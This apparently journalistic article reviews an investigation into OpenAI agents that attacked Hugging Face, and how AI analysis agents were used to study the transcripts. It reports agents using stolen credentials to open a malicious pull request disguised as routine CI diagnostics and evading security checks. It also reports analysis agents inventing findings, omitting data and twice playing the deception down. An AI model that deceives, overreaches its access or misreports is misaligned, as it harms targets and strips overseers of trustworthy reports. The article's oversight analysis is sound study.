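Transcripts can also have gaps without any falsification. Sometimes an agent's sandbox was reset to an earlier state, which wiped recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's memory. Messages on the board survived, so the board is the better record in such cases. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember sending. The researchers estimate that 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity on the board is missing from the transcripts for this reason.

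### How the analysis agents worked

Security filters like those that had blocked Hugging Face's analysis hindered the researchers until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. The model then went through all the transcripts in pieces, in twelve separate scans, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people or tampering with transcripts. For every piece, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

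Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up some of the surrounding transcripts, and wrote a report with its conclusions and the most notable examples. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from these reports and from passages the agents picked out. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the researchers did not have time to absorb the reports on several of the scans.

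Like Anthropic's hierarchical summaries, this arrangement can lose details at each level. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. An incomplete chart looks much like a complete one, so such omissions are hard to spot without checking the data.

One analysis agent also made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. Another, asked to look for anything interesting, found some real conflicts between agents but also made many claims that did not hold up when checked. The scan for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which at most six were real. A classifier that sorted messages by project could not reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer, so the researchers merged the two categories in their charts.

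Some doubts remained because the researchers could not return to the transcripts after leaving OpenAI's offices. In one passage of their report, an agent reluctantly agrees to an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. The analysis agent's notes do not make clear whether the first agent went through with the experiment, and by the time the researchers wrote the passage, they could no longer follow the notes' links to the original entries to check.

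### A malicious pull request labelled as diagnostics

Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors of judgement, often uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In the clearest case, an agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private code repositories. It gave the change the commit message "isolated diagnostics" and the title "Draft: CI diagnostics". (CI, or continuous integration, is the automatic building and testing of code.) In the accompanying text, the agent called the change temporary and asked people not to merge it. The request would have looked like routine maintenance to anyone at Hugging Face who glanced at the list of pull requests. According to OpenAI, opening the request set off an automatic process that contacted an outside address, so the change could have an effect without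 being merged.

The analysis agent that wrote up this case did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, so the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review it. The second agent suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent being analysed had received approval from the board and, for all it knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

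Neither argument excuses the pull request. The board consisted of other agents in the same attack, who had no authority over Hugging Face's code. An agent that logs in with stolen credentials also has no reason to assume that the owner has agreed. Neither analysis agent lied outright, and their write-ups may well have included most of the individual facts. But a reviewer who read only the first account could have passed over the case, and asking for a second opinion would have reassured them further.

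The second opinion came from an agent with the same leaning, so it had little value and was a poor substitute for a person checking the original. Anthropic withholds an agent's prose from the classifier in Claude Code because the agent might use it to argue for its own actions. Wijk and colleagues could not simply do the same, because they needed the reasoning to study motives. But they could have had one analysis agent judge the tool calls without the reasoning, and then had another read the reasoning. In this case the stolen credentials, the malicious code and the bland title were enough to identify the deception.

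A charitable reading can be right. Another agent wrote that a certain way of loading code would be "less suspicious", which could suggest that it wanted to fool a person. An analysis agent argued from the context that the agent was worried about an automatic filter for malicious links, and that may be right. A reviewer who treated every mild interpretation as a cover-up would sometimes see deception where there was none.

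### Could the analysis itself have been deceptive?

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it had joined other agents in activity it knew was out of scope. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it lied or deliberately misled them in its analysis. They worry that reading hundreds of transcripts about agents helping one another might have made it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no specific lie but are not confident they would have detected one.

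The pull request does not settle whether the model sympathised with whatever text it was reading or wanted to protect other agents, since either would have produced the same two lenient accounts. The first explanation is more likely because it requires less planning and fits the invented differences and the missing data, which did not obviously help any agent. Either way, a reader gets summaries that make the agents look better than they were.

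This bias most affects one of the main findings from the scans, which suggested that agents often tried to evade automatic security checks but rarely tried to deceive people. The malicious pull request is among the strongest examples of deceiving people that the scans found, and analysis agents played it down twice. If they played down other examples too, or rated them too low for anybody to read, the true number of attempts to deceive people would be higher than the scans suggested. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that their own monitors for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, though that work was unfinished. The bias has much less effect on the finding that 700 agents took part, because that finding depends almost entirely on what the agents did, not on how kindly a reader judges them.

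### Checking the messages and the clock

To check whether the third set of transcripts was complete, Wijk and colleagues again drew 100 random messages from the board. For 93 of them, an analysis agent found the exact tool call that wrote the message. For six more, it found only the agent or script responsible, and it could not trace the last one. Tracing 99 of 100 messages to an author gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 94.5 to almost 100 percent for the share of messages with an author in the set.

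This is good evidence, and the earlier version of the test had proved useful by exposing the gaps in the second set. But the test does not measure whether the analysis agents understood the transcripts. It also starts from a single board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through its package store, but agents also exchanged files on outside services.

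Timing was a separate problem. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then spread the actions in between evenly. If an agent saw the time *t*₀, took *n* further steps and then saw the time *t*₁, the estimate for step *k* is

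$$t_k=t_0+\frac{k}{n}\,(t_1-t_0)$$

Suppose an agent saw the clock at 09:00 and again 40 steps later at 09:20. The method would place the tenth step at 09:05. If the first step took 15 minutes, the tenth really happened at about 09:16.

To check the reconstructed times, OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The reconstruction was accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times were estimated. In a larger test, the researchers hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8 percent were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so this test overstates the method's accuracy, and some actions far from any known time may be hours out of place.

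OpenAI's list of events offers a further comparison:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server discloses its settings | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

The times in the two accounts agree well, but the accounts are not fully independent because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues write that the agent's first discovery was two working credentials, while OpenAI writes that it was 14. The agent may have tested two first and the rest later, or one of the summaries may be wrong. Neither report mentions the difference, and an outsider cannot resolve it without the transcript.

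### What OpenAI kept out of view

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions before the work began, including one that OpenAI requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a starting date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the takeover of further OpenAI systems after 13 July. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded.

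The researchers saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier parts of its transcript, but this finding applies only to the period before agents gained their greatest access to OpenAI's systems. The transcripts the researchers studied cover the attack on Hugging Face well but barely cover the later attack on OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The private version quoted more than 100 excerpts of reasoning verbatim. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, which paraphrases the others. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so. They add that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work apart from the free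 model use.

The paraphrases that the public reads are several steps removed from the evidence. An analysis agent usually chose the passage, the researchers paraphrased it, and OpenAI approved the result. The researchers mark paraphrases with special brackets and flag the words they are unsure of, so readers can at least see where an interpretation is doubtful.

### Too much for people to read

Wijk and colleagues call their dependence on analysis agents a serious limitation. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful accounts. But they argue that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

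A rough calculation supports them. OpenAI withheld the exact length of the transcripts, so this one assumes that a typical transcript has 3 million tokens and that a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour. Three people reading eight hours a day would cover 2.9 million tokens in six days, slightly less than one of the 1,300 transcripts.

Their argument is a good reason to use models for searching and counting, but not to accept a model's judgement of whether an agent was deceptive, because a small amount of human reading can be very informative on that question. The researchers did read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but an analysis agent had usually selected the parts. Reading them can reveal that a summary is wrong about a passage, as it did with the pull request, but it can't reveal much about passages the analysis agents never selected.

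One person reading at the same speed could read fifty randomly chosen passages of 3,000 tokens each, or 150,000 tokens in total, in about one working day. If people judged these passages before seeing the analysis agents' verdicts, they could estimate how often the analysis agents were too lenient. In practice this would take longer than a day, since the agents' messages were dense and hard to follow out of context. Fifty passages might also contain few or no cases of deception, so the reviewers would probably need to add some with known deception, such as the pull request, and check whether the analysis agents describe it plainly.
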